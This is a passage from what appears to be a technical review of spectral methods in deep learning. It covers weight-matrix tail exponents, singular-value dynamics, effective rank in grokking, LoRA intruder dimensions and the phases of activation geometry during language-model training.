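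Their remedy, FARMS, slides a window over each matrix to cut out overlapping blocks of one fixed shape. It pools the eigenvalues of all the blocks and fits the exponent to the pooled set. This makes layers of different shapes more comparable, but the researcher has to choose the size, shape and number of the blocks.

Small blocks can also hide weak structure. Suppose a learned direction is spread evenly over the rows of the 512-by-100 layer. In a 100-by-100 block, its singular value falls to 44% of the original, but the largest singular value of the noise falls only to 61%, so the direction is 28% weaker relative to the noise.

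The fitted α also depends on the cut-off. For example, the eigenvalues 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 are evenly spaced and follow no power law, but the formula for α gives 1.6 with a cut-off at 1, 3.2 with a cut-off at 5, and 6.9 with a cut-off at 8. All three values lie within the range that Martin and Mahoney report for real layers, so a fitted exponent doesn't show that the tail follows a power law.

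Researchers have replied in several ways. Martin and Mahoney compared the power law with exponential, stretched-exponential and log-normal curves, and found that a power law, sometimes with its far end cut off, always fitted best. Hu and colleagues report that fixing the number of eigenvalues in the formula works more reliably in practice than searching for the best cut-off. This makes the measurement consistent between layers, but researchers must still choose the number. Wilson and colleagues avoid a cut-off by fitting the High-Temperature Marchenko-Pastur curve to the whole spectrum, though for some matrices they first drop the five largest and five smallest eigenvalues.

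### What a heavy tail cannot show

The tail exponent depends only on the sizes of the eigenvalues, not on the directions of their eigenvectors. Multiplying a layer's weight matrix W by a random rotation leaves every singular value, and so the tail exponent, unchanged. But it scrambles the features that the layer responds to, so the layer generally loses all of its original skill. A heavy tail can help only if the directions with the largest singular values line up with features that matter for the task.

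Wang and colleagues say their experiments rule out heavy tails as a cause of good generalisation, even though Adam produced both a heavy tail and the lowest test error in their artificial task. They accept that heavy tails correlate with good generalisation in some settings, since heavy tails accompany feature learning in some of their examples.

An experiment by Wilson and colleagues supports this caution. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with shuffled labels, so the network could memorise its training set but could not learn anything useful about new images. The High-Temperature Marchenko-Pastur curve fitted its weights very well, so a good fit does not distinguish memorised noise from useful knowledge. The free energy still tracked the test loss, with a correlation of 0.82, but it could not be used to distinguish the trained network from the untrained one.

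Much of the favourable evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Martin or Mahoney co-wrote the original papers, the 2021 and 2023 comparisons, SETOL and the free-energy paper. Yaoqing Yang, who led the 2023 study, also co-wrote the papers by Hu and by Kothapalli. Wang and colleagues were independent of this group in 2022, although Zhichao Wang has since co-written the free-energy paper. Meng and Yao, also independent of the group, found that heavy tails are more likely when a classification problem is harder. These independent results confirm that training can produce heavy tails, but they don't establish the tail exponent as a general measure of quality. If harder problems produce heavier tails, comparing exponents between tasks could rank the less accurate model higher.

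### Setting learning rates and pruning

Several methods use the exponents to compare layers within one network, since those layers share the same data and training. TempBalance gives layers with larger exponents a higher learning rate, on the theory that they are undertrained. AlphaPruning sets a large share of a language model's weights to zero, removing more from layers with larger exponents.

Hu and colleagues measured how much correcting for matrix shape improves these methods. Image classifiers trained with the corrected exponents were more accurate than those trained with ordinary TempBalance. In models fine-tuned for scientific problems, the correction reduced error by up to 5.66%.

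The largest gains came in pruning. Hu and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. With 80% of the weights removed from LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the correction lowered perplexity from 96.02 to 79.42. With 70% removed from the 13-billion-parameter version by a cruder method, perplexity fell from 2,029 to 414. The unpruned models have a perplexity between 5 and 6 on similar text, so even the corrected models had lost most of their ability to predict it.

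## What individual singular directions of the weights do

What a layer has learned depends on its singular directions as well as its singular values. Researchers can track individual directions during training, or remove them from a trained model and measure what changes.

### How singular values move apart

Random disturbances push eigenvalues apart even when the network learns nothing, but eigenvalues repel each other strongly only when they are close together. For example, the matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) has eigenvalues 1.01 and 1. Changing both zeros to 0.01 moves the eigenvalues to 1.016 and 0.994, which more than doubles the gap. If the eigenvalues start at 2 and 1 instead, the same change moves each by only 0.0001.

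Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *From SGD to Spectra*, apply this to the noise from random batches. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, they derive the average rate of change of a singular value σₖ as

−η uₖᵀ(∇L)vₖ + ηD [ (m − n + 1)/(2σₖ) + Σⱼ σₖ/(σₖ² − σⱼ²) ]

Here vₖ and uₖ are the input and output directions, D is the strength of the noise, and the sum runs over the other singular values. The first term is the gradient's pull, and the last is the repulsion between singular values. When the gradient is negligible, the squared singular values follow Dyson Brownian motion, a standard model for the eigenvalues of a randomly changing matrix.

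The derivation assumes equally strong noise in every direction, which Olsen and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They tested the equation by forecasting the eight largest singular values of one layer in a small image classifier. The forecasts stayed close to the measured values for about 300 batches, then drifted away as a tail of large values formed. The forecasts also used measured gradients, so their early accuracy is little evidence for the repulsion itself. The theory's long-run distribution is less convincing because it predicted too few large singular values. It is a power of σ times exp(−cσ²), which falls off much too fast to be the power-law tail that Olsen and colleagues claim.

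A learned direction has to stand out from this noise before anyone can see it in the spectrum. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, calculate when that happens for a single-layer linear network whose target matrix has only one mode. With unlimited, uncorrelated Gaussian data, the weights after t steps are

(1 − η)ᵗ × (starting weights) + (1 − (1 − η)ᵗ) × (target)

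The noise shrinks while the signal grows, and an outlier leaves the Marchenko-Pastur bulk at

t = −ln(1 + r^(1/4) σ_W) / ln(1 − η)

where r is the number of rows divided by the number of columns and σ_W sets the size of the starting weights. Physicists call this separation the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. With r = 0.5, σ_W = 1 and η = 0.1, it comes after 5.8 steps, when the network has already learned 46% of the target. With σ_W = 4, the network has learned 77% before the outlier appears. A spectrum can thus look like pure noise while the network already does much of its task.

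Simulations of the linear model matched these predictions. For nonlinear networks, Park and colleagues could calculate only the first training step, and mainly for the first layer. They also trained a network with one hidden layer to estimate age from photographs of faces, and compared the leading input directions between runs with different random starts. At good settings the runs shared several leading directions, while at some bad ones they agreed no more than expected by chance. When the learning rate was too high, the runs again shared a leading direction, but it followed the main variation in the photographs and had little to do with age. A direction that recurs across runs may therefore be useless for the task, even though it is not noise.

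The settings also determine whether the spectrum reaches its target. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) follows 100 simulated networks, each learning to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. Their eigenvalues approached the teacher's when the starting weights and the ratio of learning rate to batch size were both small. They spread out widely when the ratio was large, and barely moved when the starting weights were very large.

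### Effective rank falls as networks train

In conventional networks, too, large singular values grow faster than small ones. Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, trained an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a language model. Each had a different architecture, and most of the settings came from earlier papers. In all four, the effective rank of nearly every weight matrix fell during training, meaning the matrix came to act mainly along fewer directions.

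Linear networks also learn their strong modes first, but the mechanism may differ. The linear theory requires the output directions of one layer to line up with the input directions of the next. Yunis and colleagues found little such alignment at the start of training and only a weak signal of it later.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, made the effective rank fall further. A plausible reason is that the gradient rebuilds only the directions that the task needs. With too much weight decay, all the singular values collapsed.

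Yunis and colleagues also trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with random ones. Both networks reached zero training error, but the inner layers of the network trained on true labels had a much lower effective rank. This makes sense because images of one class share structure that a few directions can capture, whereas each random label must be memorised separately. The result does not show that a lower rank is always better. Nobody knows the smallest rank that a given task needs, and Yunis and colleagues accept that high-rank solutions may also generalise.

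### Grokking

The closest link between rank and generalisation appeared in grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022. A small network first memorises its training examples but fails on new ones. After much more training, its test accuracy rises to nearly 100%. The usual task is modular addition, in which the network sees two numbers and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by a fixed number. For example, if the numbers are 60 and 50 and the divisor is 97, the answer is 13.

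Yunis and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all such sums. With strong weight decay, the test loss dropped when the weights became low-rank. Without weight decay, neither change happened. When trained on 90% of the sums, the network generalised without weight decay, and its weights again became low-rank. A low-rank solution is expected, because Nanda and colleagues had shown in 2023 that networks solve this task using a few waves of particular frequencies. It is harder to establish whether the falling rank causes the generalisation.

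Several later studies observed spectra without changing them directly. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) covers two other tasks, nested brackets (Dyck) and translating commands into actions (SCAN). In the bracket task, the three largest singular values of the query matrix started at 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34. By step 20,000 of one run, the first was 1.24 and the second was below 0.001. But the gap was still small when the network grokked, so the paper treats it as a consequence of grokking. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) reports that all 24 runs with weight decay grokked, compared with one of 24 without it. However, weight decay changes the size of the weights as well as their rank, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of rank.

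Two studies intervened on the spectrum. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (Li, 2026) uses a transformer that normalises its queries and keys, so multiplying a query or key matrix by a constant does not change the model's output. Ordinary weight decay multiplies all of a matrix's singular values by the same factor, so it has no direct effect on the output here. Li's alternative subtracts the same amount from each singular value. For example, 10% weight decay turns singular values of 10 and 1 into 9 and 0.9, which keeps their ratio at 10, while subtracting 0.5 from each gives 9.5 and 0.5, a ratio of 19.

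When trained on 40% of the sums, Li's network passed 95% test accuracy within 3,000 steps, while the network with ordinary weight decay stayed below 50%. A measure similar to effective rank fell from about 35 to 3 in the query and key matrices within 500 steps. These results suggest that pressure towards low rank can help, but the draft lacks repeated runs with confidence intervals. The two penalties also acted on different sets of matrices, and Li states that the results do not establish a causal link.

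Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, reached the opposite conclusion with better controls. They trained 30 one-layer transformers without normalisation and saved each one every 250 steps. All 30 memorised their training data within 250 steps, and 29 grokked, between steps 6,500 and 21,000. They looked most closely at the input matrix of the feedforward block, whose effective rank fell fastest about 900 steps *after* test accuracy reached 95%. That lag is short enough that the two events can easily look simultaneous on a plot of the whole run.

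The effective rank of that matrix fell by 60% in transformers that grokked and by 15–23% in those that only memorised. Part of this difference may come from weight decay, because six of the seven memorising networks were trained with less of it.

To test whether low rank causes grokking, Mehendale and Chopra forced a weight matrix to have low rank from the start by writing it as the product of two thin matrices. Splitting a matrix this way changes the speed of learning even at full rank, so they compared each capped network with one whose matrix was split but not capped. Capping the feedforward input matrix at 32, 24 or 16 directions did not make grokking happen earlier on average at any of the three caps, although the final solution needs at most 13. Capping the embedding matrix, which turns each number into a vector, prevented grokking in 15 of 20 runs.

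Their second architecture, a network with one hidden layer, is an even clearer counterexample. Its effective rank rose slightly until the network grokked. The rank later fell by only about 10%, and 99% of that fall came after grokking. The network also grokked without weight decay, which limits a claim in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026). That paper extends the link between grokking and low rank to image classification, and finds neither without sufficient weight decay.

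Forcing low rank therefore does not reliably trigger grokking, and a network can generalise while its weights have nearly full effective rank. Li's result may still hold for normalised networks, where ordinary weight decay is a weak baseline.

### Deleting parts of the spectrum

Deleting a singular component means setting its singular value to zero and rebuilding the matrix from the rest. When Yunis and colleagues deleted the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the last layer's, their four networks performed almost as well as before. Deleting the larger half hurt performance much more.

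The effect of deleting singular directions depends on what the researcher measures. In Mehendale and Chopra's network with one hidden layer, 65 of 128 directions were enough to preserve 99% of the test accuracy partway through training, but keeping the outputs within 10% of their original values took about 122. The right answer scored so far above the alternatives that many deletions changed the outputs without changing which answer came first.

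*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) examines three pretrained language models: BERT, Pythia with 410 million parameters, and Llama with 8 billion. In an attention layer, the query and key matrices determine which tokens exchange information, the value matrix determines what they pass on, and the attention-output matrix processes the result. The up- and down-projections belong to the feedforward layer that follows. Staats and colleagues compared each matrix's singular values with the Marchenko-Pastur law. In Pythia, they then deleted one tenth of the singular values at a time from all matrices of one type and measured the perplexity on text from books.

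| Matrices in Pythia | Departure from the noise curve | Effect of deletion on perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value | Outliers at the large end | Greatest for the largest tenth, then declining |
| Attention-output | Little | Small, except for the largest values |
| Up- and down-projection | Outliers at both ends | Greatest for the largest tenth, but the smallest tenth matters more than the middle ones |

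The smallest singular values in the feedforward layers carry information because the weight matrices there aren't square. The singular values of such a matrix all start well above zero, so training can shrink one to suppress a direction, whereas many singular values of a square matrix start near zero anyway.

These results seem to conflict with work on LASER, a method that Sharma, Ash and Misra introduced in 2023. They found that deleting small singular components from selected layers can improve a language model's answers without further training. Staats and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict to fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a model on a new task. When they fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions, deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values beforehand made no clear difference to the final accuracy, but deleting them afterwards reduced it sharply.

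The paper concludes that small singular values become important only through fine-tuning. But in its own Pythia experiments, deleting small singular values raised perplexity without any fine-tuning, so they already mattered. The BERT comparison also has another explanation, which is that fine-tuning can repair the damage from components removed beforehand but not from those removed afterwards. The warning that pruning could undo a model's safety training is reasonable, but the paper doesn't test it.

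Both findings can also be true because the experiments differ in other ways. LASER changes selected matrices and keeps the changes that help on a particular task, while Staats and colleagues changed every matrix of a type and measured how well the model predicts general text. A component that helps the model predict general text may still interfere with its answers to certain questions.

### Intruder dimensions

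Fine-tuning can also add singular directions. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, but low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the matrix W and learns an addition BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and r = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the singular vectors of models' weight matrices before and after both kinds of fine-tuning in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. They call a singular vector of the new matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every original singular vector is below a threshold. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Among the ten singular vectors with the largest singular values in each matrix, LoRA produced many intruders, while full fine-tuning produced almost none, even with thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. In the language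 model LLaMA2-7B, intruders appeared for LoRA ranks r up to at least 256, but a model fine-tuned on mathematics with r = 2,048 had none.

Models with more intruders had forgotten more of their original abilities. In RoBERTa, a smaller language model, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with loss on pretraining text, across learning rates and stages of training. In LLaMA2-7B, the correlation with forgetting was 0.59. The number of intruders was not significantly correlated with accuracy on the new task in either model.

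Shuttleworth and colleagues then shrank the largest intruder in each matrix. In a LLaMA2-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. As a control, they shrank original directions with similar singular values, and forgetting increased. This is good evidence that intruders cause some forgetting.

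The paper makes the stronger claim that LoRA's forgetting is "vastly localized" to the intruders, which is hard to reconcile with a reduction of a third. Intruders also cannot be the only cause of forgetting, because fully fine-tuned models had none and usually forgot more after training on a single task. But when RoBERTa learned six tasks in a row, each task added its own intruders, and the LoRA models lost earlier skills faster than the fully fine-tuned one.

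### Why a singular direction need not be a feature

An intruder is a new combination of the original singular vectors, so it can have a low cosine with each of them while lying entirely in the space they span. For example, a vector spread evenly over 4,096 singular vectors has a cosine of only 0.016 with each. The singular vectors are one convenient set of axes, and the concepts or patterns a network uses may lie along others.

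As with eigenvectors, directions with equal singular values can be mixed freely, and a small disturbance can strongly mix directions whose values are nearly equal. The disturbance of 0.01 that moved the eigenvalues 1.01 and 1 apart also turns their eigenvectors by 32 degrees, but it turns the eigenvectors for 2 and 1 by only 0.6 degrees. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* applies the general rule, the Davis-Kahan theorem, which bounds the rotation in terms of the size of the disturbance divided by the gap between the values.

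In the bracket task, the leading singular values of the query matrix started only about 0.03 apart, so a small change could thoroughly mix their directions. Yunis and colleagues found that the top singular vectors settled earlier in training than the lower ones, as one would expect if their singular values separate first. When several values are close together, it is safer to compare the whole space their directions span, as Park and colleagues did with the face networks.

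Singular vectors must also be perpendicular to each other, though features need not be. For example, a weight matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has two output units, and each row is the input direction its unit responds to. The matrix's input singular directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which match neither row. If the rows were the meaningful features, neither would appear among the singular vectors.

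The importance of a direction depends on the inputs as well. Deleting component k changes the layer's output for an input x by σₖ(vₖ · x)uₖ, and the average squared size of this change is

σₖ² × average of (vₖ · x)²

If the inputs typically have a component of 100 along a direction with singular value 0.2, deleting that direction removes 20 from the output. If they have a component of 1 along a direction with singular value 5, deleting it removes only 5.

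Staats and colleagues compared the singular vectors of weight matrices with the eigenvectors of the activation covariance, which are the main directions in which a layer's inputs vary. In one of BERT's up-projections, singular vectors at both ends of the spectrum had overlaps above 0.5 with some eigenvector, whereas the best match for a random direction would be about 0.12. Singular vectors in the part of the spectrum that fitted the noise curve had much lower overlaps.

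A network can need a layer whose weights look like noise, because later layers may have learned to use its output. Staats and colleagues trained an image classifier to 46% accuracy with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. When they deleted singular values that made up 80% of the total in those two layers, accuracy fell to chance. The same deletion lowered the accuracy of a fully trained version only from 53.5% to 50%.

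## The spectrum of activations during language-model training

The effect of deleting a singular direction depends on how strongly a layer's inputs vary along it. This variation has its own spectrum, which researchers can compute from the activations at each saved training checkpoint. In language models, the number of directions in use falls, rises and falls again during training, while the loss declines almost steadily.

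### How many directions the activations use

To compute the spectrum, researchers pass M texts through a model, record one activation vector of d numbers for each, and subtract the average vector. The results form a matrix F with M rows and d columns, and the activation covariance is

C = FᵀF / M

Each eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along its eigenvector.

The effective rank condenses these eigenvalues into one number. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives fractions pᵢ that add up to 1, and the effective rank is

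exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective rank equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and d if all d directions have the same variance. For example, if four directions hold 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125 of the variance, the entropy is 1.21 and the effective rank is e^1.21, or about 3.4 out of 4.

Some papers normalise the singular values of F instead of the eigenvalues of C, which gives a different effective rank. If the four fractions above are normalised singular values, the corresponding eigenvalue fractions are 0.73, 0.18, 0.045 and 0.045, and the effective rank drops to 2.3. Roy and Vetterli's original 2007 definition uses singular values, but the studies of activations described below use eigenvalues, so their effective ranks are not comparable with those for weight matrices.

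The decay exponent α describes how fast the eigenvalues shrink when ranked from largest to smallest:

λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

With α = 1, the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and with α = 2 it is a hundredth. Over 1,000 directions, these exponents correspond to effective ranks of about 180 and 5. Doubling the number of directions raises the first figure to about 277 without changing the exponent, so the exponent is more convenient for comparing models of different widths. (It moves in the opposite direction to the tail exponent of weight matrices, because ranked eigenvalues that decay with exponent α have a density with tail exponent 1 + 1/α.)

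Researchers used both measures on other systems before applying them to language models. In 2019, Stringer and coauthors used the decay of ranked eigenvalues to describe how neurons in the visual cortex of mice respond to images. In 2022, Agrawal and coauthors used the decay exponent to test vision models without labelled images. Garrido and coauthors did the same with effective rank in 2023 and named their method RankMe.

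### Collapse, expansion and compression

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed both measures through the training of two families of open models: Pythia, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and OLMo-2, from the research institute AI2, with 1 and 7 billion. At each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens through the model and kept the last layer's vector for the last token. This vector can draw on the whole text, and the model uses it directly to predict the next token.

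The effective rank went through three phases:

1. In the *warmup* phase, while the learning rate was still rising to its peak, the effective rank collapsed. An OLMo-2 model at step 1,000 produced repetitive text with little connection to its prompt.
2. In the *entropy-seeking* phase, the effective rank grew two- to threefold and the decay exponent fell.
3. In the *compression-seeking* phase, the effective rank fell again and the exponent rose, as a few directions took a growing share of the variance.

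The same sequence appeared in the middle layers, and it appeared across different numbers of texts, text lengths and datasets. Longer training runs may go through more phases, because the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training.

"Compression" is a slightly misleading name. The effective rank depends only on each direction's share of the variance, so it can fall while the variance in every direction grows. For example, if the variances in two directions grow from 1 and 1 to 9 and 3, the effective rank drops from 2 to 1.75.

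### The abilities that improve in each phase

Li and colleagues measured memorisation by comparing the Pythia models with a program that predicts the next token from the training data. The program finds the longest ending of the current text that also occurs in the data, then counts which tokens followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual trivia questions, this ending was five tokens or shorter in 89% of cases. The rank correlation between the program's probabilities and the model's therefore indicates how closely the model follows the statistics of short phrases.

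| Measure | Expansion | Compression |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with short-phrase statistics | Rises, peaking near the end | Levels off or falls slightly |
| Accuracy on SciQ, multiple-choice science questions | Rises | Rises |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | Little change | Most of the improvement |

Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short phrases during expansion and longer-range dependencies during compression. The timing is consistent with this, but the evidence that models learn longer-range dependencies during compression is weak. TriviaQA mostly tests whether a model knows a fact, so better recall could also explain the jump in scores. Recalling facts is also a form of memorisation, which the comparison with short phrases can miss.

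### A toy model of the phases

Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a small linear model that sorts inputs into classes. The model turns each input into a feature vector and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for every class, just as a language model scores every token in its vocabulary. Training minimises cross-entropy. Each step changes the features F and the weights W according to

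dF/dt = −ηAWᵀ
dW/dt = −ηFᵀA

where A holds the predicted probabilities minus the correct answers. If the two matrices start in balance, with FᵀF = WWᵀ, they stay in balance, and each singular value grows at a rate proportional to its own size. The two-layer linear network had the same property, which gave its modes their S-shaped learning curves.

Some classes occur much more often than others, just as some words do in language. The frequent classes separate first, while the main directions of F and W line up. Both directions in the simulation then grow as the model becomes more confident about these classes, which raises the effective rank. The rare classes separate last. The model has too few dimensions to give them their own directions, so it reuses existing ones, and the strongest direction grows faster than the rest, which lowers the effective rank.

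The compression phase disappeared when Li and colleagues made all classes equally common. It also disappeared when they gave the model three dimensions for four classes, which is enough because the predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between the four scores. When they replaced cross-entropy with squared error, the effective rank rose and then levelled off. If the classes were also unequally common, the model trained with squared error learned only the most common ones.

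These controls show what compression requires in the toy model, but a language model may compress its activations for other reasons. The growth rule alone cannot produce compression. If every singular value grew by the same percentage, their shares and the effective rank would stay the same. Compression requires the leading direction to grow by a larger percentage than the others, and the evidence for this comes from the simulation. The derivation also assumes perpendicular inputs, so that learning one example does not interfere with another. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic for language.

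### Changes after pretraining

Developers usually train a language model further to make it follow instructions. Li and colleagues measured the effective rank through three such stages of Tülu 3.1, a model based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

| Stage | What the model learns from | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example responses | Rises |
| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of responses, one preferred to the other | Rises |
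| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Rewards for answers that a program can check | Falls |

They link the rise in the first stage to overfitting. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned many checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on a dataset of conversations from Anthropic. Checkpoints with more pretraining reached a lower loss on similar conversations but did no better, or slightly worse, on a different dataset, AlpacaFarm. When a language model compared their answers with those of copies fine-tuned on AlpacaFarm, the win rate of the Anthropic versions fell from 14% to 9% as pretraining lengthened. The effective rank rose over the same checkpoints, but longer pretraining changes much else about a model, so this does not show that a higher effective rank makes fine-tuning more fragile.

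For reinforcement learning, they tested whether answers vary less when effective rank is lower. The models attempted each competition mathematics problem many times, and a problem counted as solved if any of k attempts was correct. Rare successes count for more when k is large. If a model solves a problem in 2 of 512 attempts, a random set of 16 attempts has a 6% chance of including a correct answer, and a random set of 256 has a 75% chance. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model beat its predecessor at k = 16 but lost to it at k = 256. It had become more reliable but had lost some solutions that the earlier model found occasionally.

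The evidence for the pattern across the three stages comes mainly from one model, trained in one order. Each stage also used different data, so the data rather than the type of training may have made the effective rank rise or fall.

### Whether the phases recur

In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to forecast series of numbers such as sensor readings or prices. One copy started from its language-trained weights and the other from random weights. In the randomly initialized copy, the average effective rank over the 28 layers fell from about 440 to about 10 within 500 steps. In the language-trained copy, the average fell gradually from about 50 to 27, although effective rank rose in layers 8 to 17.

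This copy also became worse at predicting ordinary text, and its effective rank on that text fell from about 165 to 25.

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained four models with 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. One started from random weights. The others were first trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of artificial data: nested brackets, simple algorithms such as sorting, or step-by-step derivations in formal logic. During the language training, the effective rank of the activations rose and then fell in all four models, although the timing differed between layers.

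| Study and starting point | Initial collapse | Expansion | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, language from random weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Roger and colleagues, forecasting from random weights | Yes | Claimed, no values given | Not reported |
| Roger and colleagues, forecasting after language training | No | Middle layers | Early and late layers |
| Cheng and colleagues, language | Not reported | Yes | Yes |

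The results of Cheng and colleagues therefore support the last two phases in a different architecture, and those of Roger and colleagues support the first phase on a different kind of data, but neither study clearly reproduces the whole sequence.

The model that started with logic ended with the lowest effective rank in its middle and upper layers. It also had the highest accuracy on 17 simple language tasks, scoring 87.4% while the other three scored between 76.8% and 80.3%. Pruning 40% of the weights reduced its accuracy by 14.4% of its original value, compared with 22.0–31.6% for the others. Cheng and colleagues suggest that its compact representations explain this, but they changed the training data, not the effective rank directly, so the data could have produced both effects separately. Each result also comes from a single full training run.

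### When a few large activations dominate

The eigenvalues measure variance, so a handful of very large activations can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Researchers had encountered this problem before they began tracking effective rank during training. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) describes a few "rogue" dimensions that dominate similarity measures in models such as GPT-2 and RoBERTa, mainly at full stops and at the first position of a text.

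In larger models, the first token's vector can be a thousand times longer than the others. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, studied the matrix whose rows are the vectors of all the tokens in one text. They prove that its largest squared singular value is at least

M + aR

where M is the squared length of the first token's vector, R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and a, between 0 and 1, measures how well those others line up with the first. If the first vector has length 1,000 and the other 99 have length 1, the leading direction holds more than 99.99% of the total. The effective rank is then close to 1, however varied the other 99 tokens are.

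They confirmed the cause by blocking the first-layer step that enlarges the first token in Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The entropy in the later layers then stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02.

Li and colleagues avoid the problem of the first token's enlarged activation by using only the last token of each text, but studies that pool all positions must account for it. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that this activation looks nearly the same in every text, but subtracting the overall average does not remove it, because it still differs enormously from the activations of the tokens that follow. Roger and colleagues leave out the first position for this reason.

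Another kind of outlier does occur in the last layer, where Li and colleagues took their measurements. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025), Macocco, Graichen and colleagues found last-layer dimensions with extreme values on most inputs, including 36 of the 5,120 in the largest Pythia model. Subtracting the average removes only the constant part of these values. Suppose all 5,120 dimensions varied independently and equally widely, except that those 36 varied ten times as widely as the rest. The effective rank would be about 1,290 instead of 5,120. Macocco and colleagues did not measure the covariance, so the real effect could be smaller or larger. Li and colleagues do not report results with such dimensions removed.

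### From the spectrum to ability

Li and colleagues report the correlation between effective rank and SciQ accuracy across checkpoints for six models. It was negative in all six, ranging from −0.62 to −0.89, with very small p-values. But checkpoints from one training run are not independent samples, and steady drift alone can produce such correlations, as with the free energy of weight matrices. The negative sign is also hard to interpret, because accuracy rose both during expansion, when the effective rank was rising, and during compression, when the rank was falling. The correlation over a whole run therefore depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase.

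In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained and compared 108 small models with 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings, varying settings such as batch size and weight decay. They looked mainly at the unembedding matrix, which turns the last layer's activations into a score for each token. Models whose unembedding matrix had a higher effective rank tended to have a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Among models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss, the effective rank varied from 40% to 80% of its maximum.

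The training settings explained much of this variation. Larger batches raised the effective rank of the unembedding matrix even where they made the loss worse. Stronger weight decay raised it too, although Yunis and colleagues had found the opposite in most of the weight matrices they studied. The effective rank of the last-layer activations varied much less between models and did not account for the differences in performance. (Kulkarni and colleagues cite Li's paper for the claim that a low effective rank goes with memorising phrases, which reverses its finding.)

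The activation spectrum has the same limitation as the tail exponent of weight matrices, which stays the same under a random rotation. Shuffling the vectors among the 15,000 texts only reorders the rows of F, so C and the effective rank do not change, but the model would lose nearly all of its ability to predict the next token.

Li and colleagues went beyond correlations by removing directions from trained models. They either deleted the covariance eigenvectors with the most variance or kept only those, then measured accuracy on SciQ, where each question has four options and guessing gives about 0.25.

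| Model | Unchanged | Top 10 removed | Top 50 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.835 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.906 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.970 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

The directions with the most variance were neither necessary nor sufficient for this task. Li and colleagues take this as a reason to use measures such as effective rank, which include the whole spectrum. But it is also a problem for those measures, because removing the top directions can change them greatly. In a spectrum of 1,000 directions with a decay exponent of 1, removing the top ten raises the effective rank from about 180 to about 470. Yet removing the top directions changed accuracy by about 0.01 at most in all six models tested.

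The large directions may still matter for other tasks. When Macocco and colleagues set the 36 outlier dimensions of the largest Pythia model to zero, its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 43.0% to 34.3%, while removing the same number of random dimensions made almost no difference. The model also chose common words less often, which suggests these dimensions help it favour frequent tokens. That preference is useful for predicting ordinary text, but it would do little to help the model choose among four answers to a science question.

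## Training on pairs as a search for a graph's eigenvectors

The covariance of a network's activations shows which directions the network uses after training. For some methods that train on pairs of related items, such as two crops of one photograph, theory can predict these directions in advance. Under certain assumptions, the ideal network outputs the leading eigenvectors of a graph that links the paired items.

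### A graph of altered images

Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. A program makes two altered copies of an image, for example by cropping it, blurring it or distorting its colours. The network turns each copy into a vector of k numbers, and the loss is lower when the two copies have similar vectors and copies of different images have dissimilar ones. Without the second condition, the network could collapse, which means giving every image the same vector. To test the network, researchers freeze it and fit a linear classifier to its vectors, using labelled images.

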